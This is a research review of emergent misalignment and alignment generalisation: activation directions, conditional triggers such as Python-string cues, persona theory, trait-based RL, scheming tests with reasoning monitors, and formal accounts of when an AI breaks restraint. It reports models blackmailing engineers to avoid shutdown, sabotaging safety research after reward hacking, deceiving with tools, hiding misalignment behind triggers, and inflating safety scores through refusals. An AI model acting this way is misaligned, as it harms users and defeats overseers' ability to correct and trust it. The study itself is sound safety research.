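Suppose a model's activity consisted of only three numbers, averaging (2, 5, 1) for misaligned responses and (2, 1, 4) for aligned ones. The difference is (0, 4, −3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives *v* = (0, 0.8, −0.6). A new response with activity (1, 3, 1) scores 0 + 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8, which leans toward the misaligned side. A response with activity (1, 1, 3) scores −1.

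A direction can separate two groups of responses without influencing them. To test for influence, Drake and Eberstadt took the direction from one model and added it to the activity of another that shared only its pretraining. In the largest test, 3.55 per cent of the second model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.90 per cent with a random direction of the same size, 0.38 per cent with a direction for sentiment, and 0.55 per cent with nothing added. The effect is small but specific to the direction. In repeats with directions from three separately trained models, the rate averaged 2.83 per cent, against about 1.1 per cent for random directions. A fourth model gave too few misaligned answers for the researchers to compute a direction.

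The reverse test removes the direction *v* by replacing each activation *h* with *h* − (*h · v*)*v*. In a model trained on bad medical advice, this reduced misaligned answers from 21.4 to 9.8 per cent. Removing a random direction had no effect, and neither did removing *v* from a model trained on insecure code. Removing the model's own direction in every layer reduced the rate to 3.1 per cent but made its answers less coherent.

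Drake and Eberstadt also tested the erosion explanation directly. They computed a direction from the base model to its aligned version and measured how far each fine-tuned copy of the aligned version had moved back along it. Copies trained on insecure code had moved back about as far as copies trained on secure code. Only copies trained on insecure code with a fine-tuning method that uses little compute had moved in the misaligned direction, and only those became broadly misaligned.

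### Why the broad fault can be easier to learn

Soligo's failed attempt to confine bad advice to medicine suggested that models learn the broad fault more easily than the narrow one. The earlier count of bits may explain why. A pretrained model already contains a malicious or careless character, so strengthening that character is a small change that helps on every training example. To give bad advice only about medicine, the model must also learn to stay honest about everything else.

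If so, a method that can make only small changes should produce more broad misalignment, and Drake and Eberstadt found this with insecure code. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The rank limits how complex the addition can be. The table gives results for a model with 32 billion weights.

| Training method | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
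|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% |
| All weights | 0.3% |

With more capacity, the model apparently learned a separate habit for code instead of adopting a bad character, so a patchwork can form when the network has room for it. But the pattern did not appear in models with 7 or 14 billion weights, and it did not hold for every kind of bad training data. Training all the weights on bad medical advice still produced about 22 per cent misaligned answers. Risky financial advice produced 13.9 per cent, and dangerous advice about extreme sports produced 6.4 per cent, although independent ratings found the sports advice the most openly harmful. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the result depends on how close a task already lies to broad misalignment inside the model. Bad medical advice may lie so close that no narrow solution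 is more efficient than the broad one.

### Whether different faults share one direction

In 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on different data developed similar directions for misalignment, and that removing such a direction reduced the misaligned behaviour. If a single direction led to bad advice on medicine, money and sport, that would be strong evidence of a core.

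Drake and Eberstadt found much less agreement. They compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. All the activity in a language model tends to lean in a few common directions, which makes unrelated directions look alike, so they corrected for this. The correction reduced the cosine between the directions for financial advice and sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04.

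| Pair of training sets | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|
| Insecure code and medical advice | 0.27 |
| Medical and financial advice | 0.12 |
| Insecure code and sports advice | 0.11 |
| Medical and sports advice | 0.10 |
| Financial and sports advice | 0.04 |
| Insecure code and financial advice | 0.03 |

For comparison, separate training runs on insecure code gave directions with cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. All six pairs in the table overlapped more than an unrelated direction did, but the overlap was slight except between code and medicine. The correction may partly explain the disagreement with Soligo, Turner and colleagues, though the studies also differ in models and training. In Drake and Eberstadt's models, misalignment looks like a group of loosely related characters.

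### Selecting a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic fit these findings into the persona selection model, an idea they credit to many earlier writers. In pretraining, a language model learns to portray a huge range of characters, because predicting a novel or a forum argument well requires some account of the people in it. Post-training then picks out and refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly deal with that character. One can predict what a training example will teach by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request.

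Suppose that before training, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the Assistant is a decent programmer rather than a malicious one, and that a malicious programmer is twice as likely to hand over flawed code without a warning. Each such example doubles the odds of malice, so after ten examples they are about even (2¹⁰ = 1,024). If the user asks for flawed code to teach a class, both characters would supply it, so no number of examples changes the odds. This matches the result for the control model, which was trained on the same code and stayed well behaved.

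The same reasoning explains why training a model to use old-fashioned names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as a character living in the 19th century would. Marks and colleagues also describe work by Lu and colleagues on an "Assistant Axis", a direction with the Assistant at one extreme, close to helpful professionals. This direction exists before post-training. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, move the model away from the Assistant's end, and its behaviour changes accordingly.

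Taken literally, though, these odds would make malice certain after six thousand examples, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only a fifth of the questions, while writing insecure code more than four-fifths of the time. A malicious character might hide its malice on some questions. The training may also have strengthened several characters at once, including a merely careless one, or taught the model to behave badly mainly around code.

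The persona selection model is also hard to refute. When an assistant says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or contradicts itself within two sentences, Marks and colleagues attribute the error to the underlying network portraying a sensible character poorly. That may well be right, but few results would count against a theory that can attribute human-like behaviour to the character and all other behaviour to the network's errors in portraying it. Its predictions about training are easier to test, because researchers can make them before they run the experiment.

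### Bad conduct behind a cue

Betley and colleagues had already found that asking for the answer inside Python code raised the rate of misaligned answers in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed how completely a cue can control the effect. They fine-tuned models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the usual questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

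| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who asked only the usual questions would have passed all four models. The cue can also be a topic. GPT-4o was trained on a mixture of recipes in which the fish recipes contained poison and the others were safe. It then gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead.

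This changes how to read some earlier results. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to make a misaligned GPT-4o behave well again on their test questions. But when Dubiński and colleagues gave models trained on insecure code up to 10,000 examples of good conversation, the misalignment still returned when a prompt resembled the coding data. Wang and colleagues also saw the toxic persona feature rise when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while their misalignment score was still zero. Dubiński and colleagues found misaligned answers at 5 per cent insecure code when prompts resembled the coding data, so the feature may have reflected misalignment that Wang and colleagues' questions didn't elicit.

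Even the control set with the innocent user can produce misalignment. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on it, the model showed significant misalignment on questions that contained cues from the training prompts. They found a similar effect with inoculation prompting, in which developers add a line to the training prompts that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the behaviour no longer implies a bad character. The added line became a trigger for misalignment, as did lines of similar form with the opposite meaning.

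That last result fits poorly with a theory in which the model works out what kind of character would act this way, because an instruction with the opposite meaning should then call up the opposite character. Responding to the instruction's form is closer to the shallow heuristics of the patchwork view. The triggers in these models are narrow and sometimes superficial, but each one sets off a broad range of bad conduct that the training data never contained. Dubiński and colleagues call these patterns of behavior "conditional personas".

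Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, doubt that emergent misalignment is as robust as earlier work suggested. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and sound financial advice. The risky advice produced emergent misalignment, and 40 examples of sound advice at first seemed to remove it permanently. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. Internal signs that earlier researchers had linked to the onset of misalignment also did not consistently track the model's behaviour. The study covers only one model, but it shows that the effect of a superficial property of the data can easily be mistaken for a change in the model's character.

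### A core of character or a skill of portrayal

The evidence rules out a pure patchwork of learned heuristics, at least in the models studied, because some internal variables affect behavior across many subjects and narrow training can change them. It is less clear what these variables represent.

The general part could be a core of character, in which being honest, careful and kind are connected roughly as they are in a person of good character. Strengthening this core would improve the model's conduct everywhere, including in situations its developers had not thought of. Or the general part could be a skill of portraying characters, with a decent one selected by default. What generalises would then be a capability that works as well for a villain as for a helpful assistant, and good conduct would depend on the decent character staying selected. In Soares's terms, the model's aims would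 still be a free parameter.

Most of the evidence so far favours the view that models learn a skill of portraying characters. The features that drive misalignment in the Assistant are also active on fictional villains. Drake and Eberstadt could detect the misaligned direction in a base model, though adding it there mostly produced incoherent text. A Python string or a fishing trip can change the character during ordinary use. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning for a character changed how models behaved across many settings while preserving their general capabilities. This resembles Soares's story, in which a model stays competent while its conduct changes everywhere, but here researchers caused the change by training on bad examples rather than by making the model more capable.

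A model that can play many characters could still have a default character that is hard to dislodge. Most of these experiments used fine-tuning designed to change the model, so they provide little evidence about how much pressure a character would withstand if developers had trained it heavily and in many contexts.

Researchers could separate the two possibilities by training a model to be more honest in its own conversations, then asking it to write the dialogue of a con artist in a novel. If the training had strengthened a core of character, the con artist should become more honest too, or at least less convincing. If it had changed only the default, the con artist should lie as convincingly as before. But the con artist might also lie that well because the model had learned to treat fiction as an exception, so researchers would also need to check whether the features for honesty had changed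 in both settings.

The persona selection model also leaves open whether the Assistant is the only thing in the system that pursues goals. Marks and colleagues contrast two extremes. In one, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own, so making the Assistant good would be enough. In the other, the network has its own aims and plays the Assistant because doing so serves them, so tests of the Assistant's character would reveal nothing about those aims. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They also warn that researchers may find it easier to recognise features a model carries over from pretraining than ones it develops later, so current methods could make the Assistant look more like a familiar human character than it is.

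## How far training in good conduct carries over

If good conduct generalizes from narrow training as easily as bad conduct does in emergent misalignment, developers will not have to train a model for every situation it might be used in, and alignment will look much less like a patchwork.

### Rewarding good conduct in ordinary conversations

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this in training experiments published in June 2026. They started from fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, planning for what could go wrong, and corrigibility, which means accepting correction or shutdown. A language model wrote realistic conversations that called for one of these traits in one of twelve fields, such as health, law or engineering. In one conversation, a user is writing a blog post about turmeric and Crohn's disease and cannot find a clinical trial the assistant cited earlier. Under the grading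 criteria, the assistant should withdraw the claim plainly and not invent another source.

Two copies of one OpenAI model then went through the same amount of RL. The baseline copy trained only on OpenAI's standard data. For the other copy, the new conversations replaced 5 per cent of that data. On fresh conversations of the same kind, the baseline scored 0.406 and the trait-trained copy 0.607. Its score for corrigibility, the trait that matters most to Soares and Yudkowsky, rose from 0.264 to 0.468, but it still fell short of the criteria more often than not.

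The researchers also used 53 evaluations that other people, or other teams at OpenAI, had built separately. The trait-trained copy did better than the baseline on 44 of them, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

In a stricter version of the experiment, the 5 per cent consisted only of health conversations. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, 14 of them significantly, and did significantly worse on one. The average gain was 11.3 points. On coding tasks with no honest solution, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. A habit of withdrawing doubtful medical claims should not improve conduct in programming, so separate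 learned patterns cannot easily explain the coding result. Training that left out health and science also improved the model's results on health tests.

For comparison, Huan and colleagues raised a model's programming score by 11 points using RL on mathematics alone. The models and scales differ too much to compare the results exactly, but these figures don't suggest that good conduct carries over less well than skill.

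The improvement came from what the grader rewarded, not from the conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same conversations but rewarded it for being generally helpful and following instructions. That copy showed no significant gain on any of ten representative tests, while the trait-trained copy improved significantly on seven. Developers therefore have to choose the right thing to reward, and Bushnaq thinks they will get that choice wrong.

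Many of the outside tests may depend on honesty, which the training rewarded directly. The researchers accept this and consider it part of their hypothesis that a few broad traits govern conduct across many situations. An average can also hide limits to the effect's reach. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that narrow bad training has less effect on prompts that a model represents as further from the training data, and the effect of good training may fade with distance too.

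The trait-trained copy also became more capable. Its score rose from 71.5 to 76.2 per cent on graduate-level science questions, and from 23.4 to 30.5 per cent on a test of software engineering, so the model did not give up skill for good conduct. But a model that checks its assumptions and admits its mistakes will probably do better on both tests, so part of what carried over may be careful work, which is a capability.

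All these models belong to OpenAI, and many of the tests are internal, so outsiders cannot repeat the whole experiment. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) provides some support from elsewhere. It describes taking a model that had learned only to be helpful and fine-tuning it on examples that followed a written set of principles. The model's safety improved even in categories that the researchers had removed from the examples. However, the approach to ethics that worked best on familiar tests did not always work best on less familiar ones.

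### How much of the gain is refusal

Part of the improvement could come from refusing more requests. The trait-trained copy refused 23.9 per cent of prompts in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2 per cent for the baseline. In everyday chat, refusals rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. To separate the effect of refusals from that of better answers, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the two copies on prompts that both had answered. The table gives some of the results, where higher scores mean better conduct.

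| Test | Refusals, baseline | Refusals, trait-trained | Score when both answered, baseline | Score when both answered, trait-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | 3.4% | 1.7% | 0.145 | 0.364 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 7.0% | 40.0% | 0.874 | 1.000 |
| Medical questions | 0.7% | 8.5% | 0.338 | 0.417 |
| Deceptive use of tools | 14.5% | 30.6% | 0.050 | 0.122 |
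| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 13.5% | 24.1% | 0.792 | 0.808 |
| Scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | 0.549 | 0.551 |
| Deception in written reasoning | 11.5% | 17.7% | 0.613 | 0.610 |

The trait-trained copy did better on 19 of 20 tests, with an average gain of 0.110. The average gain was 0.199 on the seven tests that used conversations like those in training, but only 0.061 on the other 13.

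The coding result holds up well, because the trait-trained copy cheated less even though it refused less often. On scheming and deception in reasoning, its advantage disappears when both copies answer. Refusing may be the right response in some of these tests, so the original gains still have some value, but a refusal does not show that the model would have done the task honestly.

Even the coding result depends on how the researchers measured it. In a separate analysis of the same kind of impossible task, the rate of misconduct was nearly the same for the baseline (49.7 per cent) and the trait-trained copy (47.3 per cent). The paper does not reconcile this with the large gain in its main results.

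### Hidden misconduct and awareness of tests

A scheming model pursues an aim of its own while appearing to do what people want. Training against scheming could teach the model to hide the aim instead of dropping it. Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for signs of scheming with two tests from Schoen and colleagues' 2025 work on anti-scheming training. The trait-trained copy misbehaved in 39.4 per cent of cases on the scheming test, compared with 68.0 per cent for the baseline. On the test of deceptive tool use, it still deceived in 67.8 per cent of cases, compared with 91.3 per cent for the baseline.

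They then had another model read the reasoning and try to spot misconduct. This monitor's score is

share of misconduct it catches × share of good conduct it clears.

A monitor that is right 95 per cent of the time in both cases scores 0.90. The score rose from 0.740 to 0.907 on the scheming test and from 0.858 to 0.888 on the tool test. If the training had taught the model to conceal its aims in its reasoning, the monitor should have done worse. The check would miss a model whose written reasoning no longer reflected how it made decisions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described the school method for a sum it had done another way.

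A model may also behave better because it recognises that someone is testing it. Sixteen of the 53 outside evaluations use material from real traffic on OpenAI's products, which should give the model fewer clues that it is in a test. The trait-trained copy beat the baseline on 14 of these 16, but its average gain across them was only 3.6 points. The average gain over all 53 was 9.1 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37, more than three times the gain on realistic material. Awareness of tests could explain the gap, but so could the content, since ordinary traffic contains fewer hard cases and leaves less room to improve.

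### Resistance to pressure

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether the improvement holds up under pressure by starting conversations with instructions telling the model to play a medical adviser who gives misleading guidance. On five health and mental-health tests, the baseline's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained copy's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Instructions to play a careful adviser raised both scores by about 0.09, so the trait-trained copy had not simply become less responsive to instructions. These tests cover only health, so they don't show how well good conduct holds up under pressure in other fields.

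The researchers also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, which causes emergent misalignment. The trait-trained model's score on a health benchmark fell by 0.31, nearly as much as the comparison model's drop of 0.35. But the harm spread much less to three broader tests of alignment, where the trait-trained model lost an average of 0.10 and the comparison model lost 0.36.

In this case, though, the comparison model was an earlier version that had not gone through RL. Any long run of RL might make a model's behaviour harder to shift, whether or not it rewards good traits. The researchers say their result does not distinguish between these explanations. A comparison with a copy trained on the standard RL data, which they already had, would have done so.

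### From conversation to action

When good conduct carries over from health to programming, the subject changes, but the model is still mostly answering questions. It faces different choices when it acts on someone's behalf, with access to email, files and other tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) revisits an earlier finding that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas of this sort, with some blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. The Claude 4 family, Anthropic's leading models at the time, had the problem too.

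Anthropic now attributes much of the misconduct to gaps in Claude 4's alignment training, almost all of which consisted of chat without tool use. That had been enough for models used mainly for conversation, but not for agents. When Anthropic ran a smaller version of its post-training, with an emphasis on alignment data, on a smaller model, the rate of misconduct in the dilemmas fell only slightly and soon stopped falling.

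This is the best evidence in the training experiments for a patchwork. The model had learned to behave well in conversation, and more of the same training did not make it behave well as an agent. The OpenAI result on deceptive tool use is a little more hopeful, since the rate of deception fell by 23.5 points even though the training did not explicitly reward good conduct with tools. The two companies used different data and tests, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's conversations taught something more general or its tool test was closer to the training.

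*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other failures of this kind in newer models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. These case studies can show that a failure exists but not how common it is.

RL on agentic tasks can also teach misconduct that spreads to other behavior. Jagadeesh and colleagues recount a 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic took models pretrained on text about reward hacks and trained them on tasks where hacking worked. At about the time the models learned to exploit the rewards, they also began to misbehave in other ways, and some tried to sabotage safety research. Reframing the hacking during training, as in inoculation prompting, reduced the spread.

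Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, followed this up at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, without using a company's production training. They found only some emergent misalignment. According to one reply under their post, misalignment was rare and the error bars were wide, which makes it hard to say whether reframing helped.

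Developers therefore need to know whether good conduct survives the RL that makes a model more skilled. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents that devised training to correct ten such failures, but the company says it did not test whether the gains persist after extensive RL on other tasks.

### Whether good conduct just gets less training

Those who doubt that skills and values differ in nature can point out that values receive little training. *Alignment Pretraining* gives figures for one open training recipe. The models were trained on 550 billion tokens before post-training, almost none of them chosen to improve conduct. Fine-tuning then used 2.15 million conversations, of which 150,000 (7 per cent) concerned safety. A further stage used 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, including 26,000 about safety. Fine-tuning covered about 4 billion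 tokens, so if the safety conversations were of average length, they came to roughly 280 million tokens, about one two-thousandth of the amount used before post-training.

Most of the safety examples also dealt with misuse, such as toxic content and dangerous requests. They had little to do with deception or power-seeking by the model itself, which are the failures Soares and Yudkowsky expect.

To test the effect of earlier training, the researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. For some models, about 1 per cent of the training text was invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. Each document described an AI that chose either the aligned or the misaligned action and explained why. The researchers then asked the models to choose between two actions, such as making a successor loyal to its developers or to the model's own values. The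 table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Text the model read | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

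The second column of results tests transfer, because the researchers wrote no documents for those situations. The aligned documents helped there as much as on the questions they matched, but the misaligned documents had no effect there. All the models then went through the same post-training. When prompted for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs then chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model.

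Starting early made little difference. One model was trained on the aligned documents only in an extra stage at the end, and on about a tenth as many of them. After post-training, and without the special prompt, it chose the misaligned action 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for the model trained on them throughout. So if alignment training has weak results, the cause is more likely to be its small amount or its content than its late timing. Training on the documents also lowered average scores on seven capability benchmarks by 2 to 4 points.

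These results come from short two-choice questions, which show what a model predicts an AI assistant would choose, not what the model would do over a long task. The researchers had the resources for only one training run for each kind of text. They also tested whether aligned documents protect a model from emergent misalignment, and found that the documents did not.

Other work uses documents in the same way with newer models. Li and colleagues gave two models different documents about their rules, then put both through identical alignment training. The models ended up with different values, which shows that what a model has read affects what it learns from ambiguous examples. Li and colleagues also used the method to reduce misconduct by agents. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, Kutasov and colleagues found that documents explaining the reasons for good conduct worked better on unfamiliar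 tests than examples of good conduct alone, and that some of the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

### When a few examples point the other way

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for conditions under which such methods fail. They invented a world in which an AI assigns ships' crews to trading runs. It can follow a Charter, which shares the work out fairly through a series of rules, or it can choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained models of up to 110 billion weights in three stages:

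1. The model reads documents about AI dispatchers that follow the Charter, or about dispatchers that maximise profit.
2. It learns to follow instructions in general.
3. It learns the task from 8,192 examples in which the Charter and profit lead to the same choice.

The researchers then tested the models on cases where following the Charter and maximising profit required different choices. After training on 190 million tokens about the Charter, the largest model followed it 90 per cent of the time. The version trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. The documents had determined a choice that the examples left open, which is what developers hope for.

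The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with cases where the assistant chose profit over the Charter. The model first trained on text about the Charter now followed it only 13 per cent of the time. The reverse change had a weaker effect. When 2 per cent of the examples favoured the Charter, the model first trained on text about profit chose the cheapest crew 46 per cent of the time.

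A small share of contrary examples can have this effect because the other 98 per cent are ambiguous and carry no information about which motive is right. Suppose the model starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the Charter, and each contrary example multiplies the odds for profit by 1.025. After 164 contrary examples, the odds for profit have grown by a factor of 1.025¹⁶⁴, or about 57. They are then about 6 to 1, which would mean following the Charter about 14 per cent of the time. Networks do not update odds in exactly this way, but the calculation shows why having many ambiguous examples gives no protection.

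In real training, the contrary examples could be those where a rater preferred flattery or a faulty test rewarded a hack. Even if these are rare, they might make up most of the examples that affect which motive the model adopts. Developers can add examples that favour the right motive, but Baines and colleagues found that this did not fully solve the problem. When 10 per cent of the examples favoured the Charter and 10 per cent favoured profit, the motive the model had learned from documents still weakened, whichever of the two it was.

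A developer would not have detected the change by asking the models about their values in ordinary conversation. The model that followed the Charter and the one that had mostly stopped following it had about the same knowledge of its rules and were about equally likely to state a preference for rules over profit.

RL also weakened the effect of the documents. In a different model, trained to copy answers to ambiguous cases, reading about the Charter increased Charter-following by 34 per cent over a control. With RL and no written reasoning, the increase was 8 per cent. Models that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew. The researchers could not tell whether these models had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them.

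### Rules that training never demonstrates

Developers cannot demonstrate every kind of good conduct, so they need a model to apply rules it has only read about. Baines and colleagues trained models on examples that all followed the Charter but demonstrated only five of its seven clauses. The largest model learned those five almost perfectly. It followed the other two 53 per cent of the time if it had read about the Charter, and 19 per cent if it had not. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed AIs applying the two clauses with descriptions of the clauses.

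The Charter may be an unusually hard case. Its clauses rank crews by factors such as how many runs they have had this year and how long ago the last one was. Even a fair-minded person couldn't work out one clause from the others. Honesty in medicine and honesty in programming have much more in common than these clauses do, and both appear often in pretraining data. This may explain why training on health conversations at OpenAI had such wide effects, while training on examples of five clauses did little to teach the other two.

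The same researchers found a similar weakness in a coding skill. They invented a dialect of the programming language Python, with rules such as ending each line with two semicolons, and had models read documents about it. Larger models read more, up to 200 million tokens. The researchers then trained the models on programs that used four of the dialect's rules. The models used those four rules increasingly often, but used four other rules from the documents less often. The dialect has nothing to do with values, so the failure to apply rules that weren't demonstrated is not specific to alignment.

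Most of these experiments had only one training run per condition, and the researchers, who could copy only public methods, expect that large companies have better ones. Other results are also mixed. According to the researchers, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of such documents tended to disappear during reasoning training, and found no clear improvement on realistic tests.

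Unequal training therefore explains part of the asymmetry, but the content of the data seems to matter more than the amount. Anthropic gained little from more alignment training in chat, while OpenAI got broad gains from replacing 5 per cent of its RL data with difficult cases and suitable rewards. Content also matters for skills, since models improved at logic puzzles and questions about tables mainly after training on examples of each. A machine can often produce and check the missing examples for a skill, but with conduct someone has to notice which situations are missing and judge the right answer in each. The experiments so far cover only situations in which people can still do that.

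## Whether rising capability breaks learned safe behaviour

A model whose good conduct comes from a patchwork of learned heuristics will behave well as long as it stays in situations the heuristics cover. Greater capability could take it outside those situations in several ways, which call for different remedies. Only some of these ways depend on a general core of capabilities.

### Options that no example covered

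A more capable model has more choices. Suppose a developer trains an assistant never to reveal a password that a user has given it. The assistant cannot break into other computers, so nobody writes examples about passwords it might find by itself. A later model can find them, but its training doesn't directly cover what to do with them. Such failures should appear in tasks where the new choices exist, while the model still passes every older test. One new skill is enough to cause them, even without a general core, and training on examples of the new situation should fix them.

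Joe Carlsmith doubts that such gaps have to be fatal. In the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he grants that an AI's motives may be a tangle of strange drives. But his goal is AIs that follow instructions safely, which he thinks doesn't require drives that match human values in every detail. The AI only has to reject options for "rogue behaviour", such as resisting shutdown, in the dangerous situations it actually meets. He compares this to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use even though they make some mistakes no person would make. He also asks people who treat bad conduct in unfamiliar situations as evidence of danger to count good conduct in those situations too.

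The comparison with classifiers is too kind to AI agents, because an agent's rare failure can do far more damage than a wrong label. Developers also run agents in very large numbers. If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious misconduct and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one case in 20,000 runs is

1 − 0.9999²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.86.

A model can therefore become more dangerous through wider use, even if its conduct in each run stays the same.

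### Goals that make restraint costly

Soares expects a capable system's own reasoning to work against its training to accept shutdown, because staying in operation helps a system achieve almost any goal. He compares that training to errors in arithmetic, which people stop making once they understand arithmetic properly. More training examples might not help, because accepting shutdown would still interfere with the system's goal.

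Carlsmith lists four things that affect whether an AI goes rogue: how satisfied it is with its best permitted option (*S*), how averse it is to rogue actions themselves (*I*, for inhibition), how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt (*F*), and how much it wants the power that success would bring (*A*). If *p* is the chance of success, a rough rule is that the AI breaks its restraint when

*pA* − (1 − *p*)*F* − *I* > *S*.

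If we set *A* and *F* to 10, *I* to 3 and *S* to 4, all invented numbers, the AI goes rogue only when *p* is above 0.85. An AI with a 50 per cent chance of success therefore behaves well, but one with the same values and a 90 per cent chance does not. If the inhibition *I* is 7 instead of 3, the AI does not go rogue even when success is certain.

Rising capability can therefore overcome a weak inhibition without changing the model's values, but a strong enough inhibition will hold. Carlsmith concedes that the AI may look for the "nearest unblocked strategy", a way around its inhibitions to get what it wants. For example, it might have an inhibition of strength 7 against lying to its operators but only 1 against leaving something out of a report.

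Misconduct driven by subgoals requires more general ability than misconduct made possible by a new option, because the system has to recognise, in a setting it has never seen, that a shutdown or a lack of resources would interfere with its goal. If subgoals are driving misconduct, it should increase as good behaviour interferes more with a system's goal, and systems with unrelated goals should pursue the same few subgoals.

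### Values that become more consistent

A model might also change its values by thinking about them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses "value systematization" to mean an agent coming to see several of its values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Suppose training has taught a model to be honest with users, protect their health and let its operators shut it down. The model might decide that all three matter because they serve the users' welfare. It could then become more honest in fields its training never covered, but resist a shutdown that would leave a patient without advice.

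This can happen without anyone rewarding the resistance. Bushnaq's model, which might combine niceness and sycophancy into a new trait, would change similarly. Many behaviours should shift together, probably after long reflection, and the model should be able to state the principle behind the shift. This process depends on a general core more than the others do, because the model must apply abstract reasoning to its own values. The model also needs a way to retain its conclusions, or it must reach them again in every task.

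To test whether more capable models have more consistent preferences, researchers can ask models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no single ranking fits its choices. Fewer such cycles in more capable models would mean that their stated preferences were more consistent. It wouldn't show that the preferences were good, or that the models would act on them.

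### Training that rewards the wrong conduct

The training that makes a model more capable can also undo its safe behaviour. In RL on long tasks, successful reward hacking can reinforce behaviour that the safety examples discouraged. More capable models find more flaws in graders, and longer tasks give them more time to look. If this is the cause, the misconduct should grow during training, resemble the tricks that earned rewards, and decline when developers correct the grading. This can happen without a general core, although work on emergent misalignment suggests that a habit of reward hacking could spread to other behaviour.

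Even perfect grading of tasks such as programming would not teach a model to preserve human control, because those tasks rarely put that control at stake. A model's habits during a week-long task will also probably come mainly from the training that taught it to work for that long. Short conversations about ethics may have little influence on those habits. Anthropic found, for example, that its chat-based alignment training did not carry over to agents.

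### Systematic and random failures

If a stable goal or a newly consistent set of values drives a model's failures, the model should tend to go wrong in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether errors have this pattern. They generally gave a model each task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

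Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is how much its behaviour differs between attempts. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and a model whose errors have no consistent direction scores 1.

The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repair, and questions about risks from advanced AI. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, partly because harder questions take more thought. But among attempts at the same science question or coding task, the longer ones were still more incoherent, although they were about as successful as the shorter ones.

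Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. The larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. They conclude that future AIs will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They think this makes research on reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important.

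Error-incoherence can rise even as random error falls, if systematic error falls faster. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.20, so its error-incoherence is 40 per cent. A larger model with a squared bias of 0.05 and a variance of 0.10 has an error-incoherence of 67 per cent, although it makes half as much random error.

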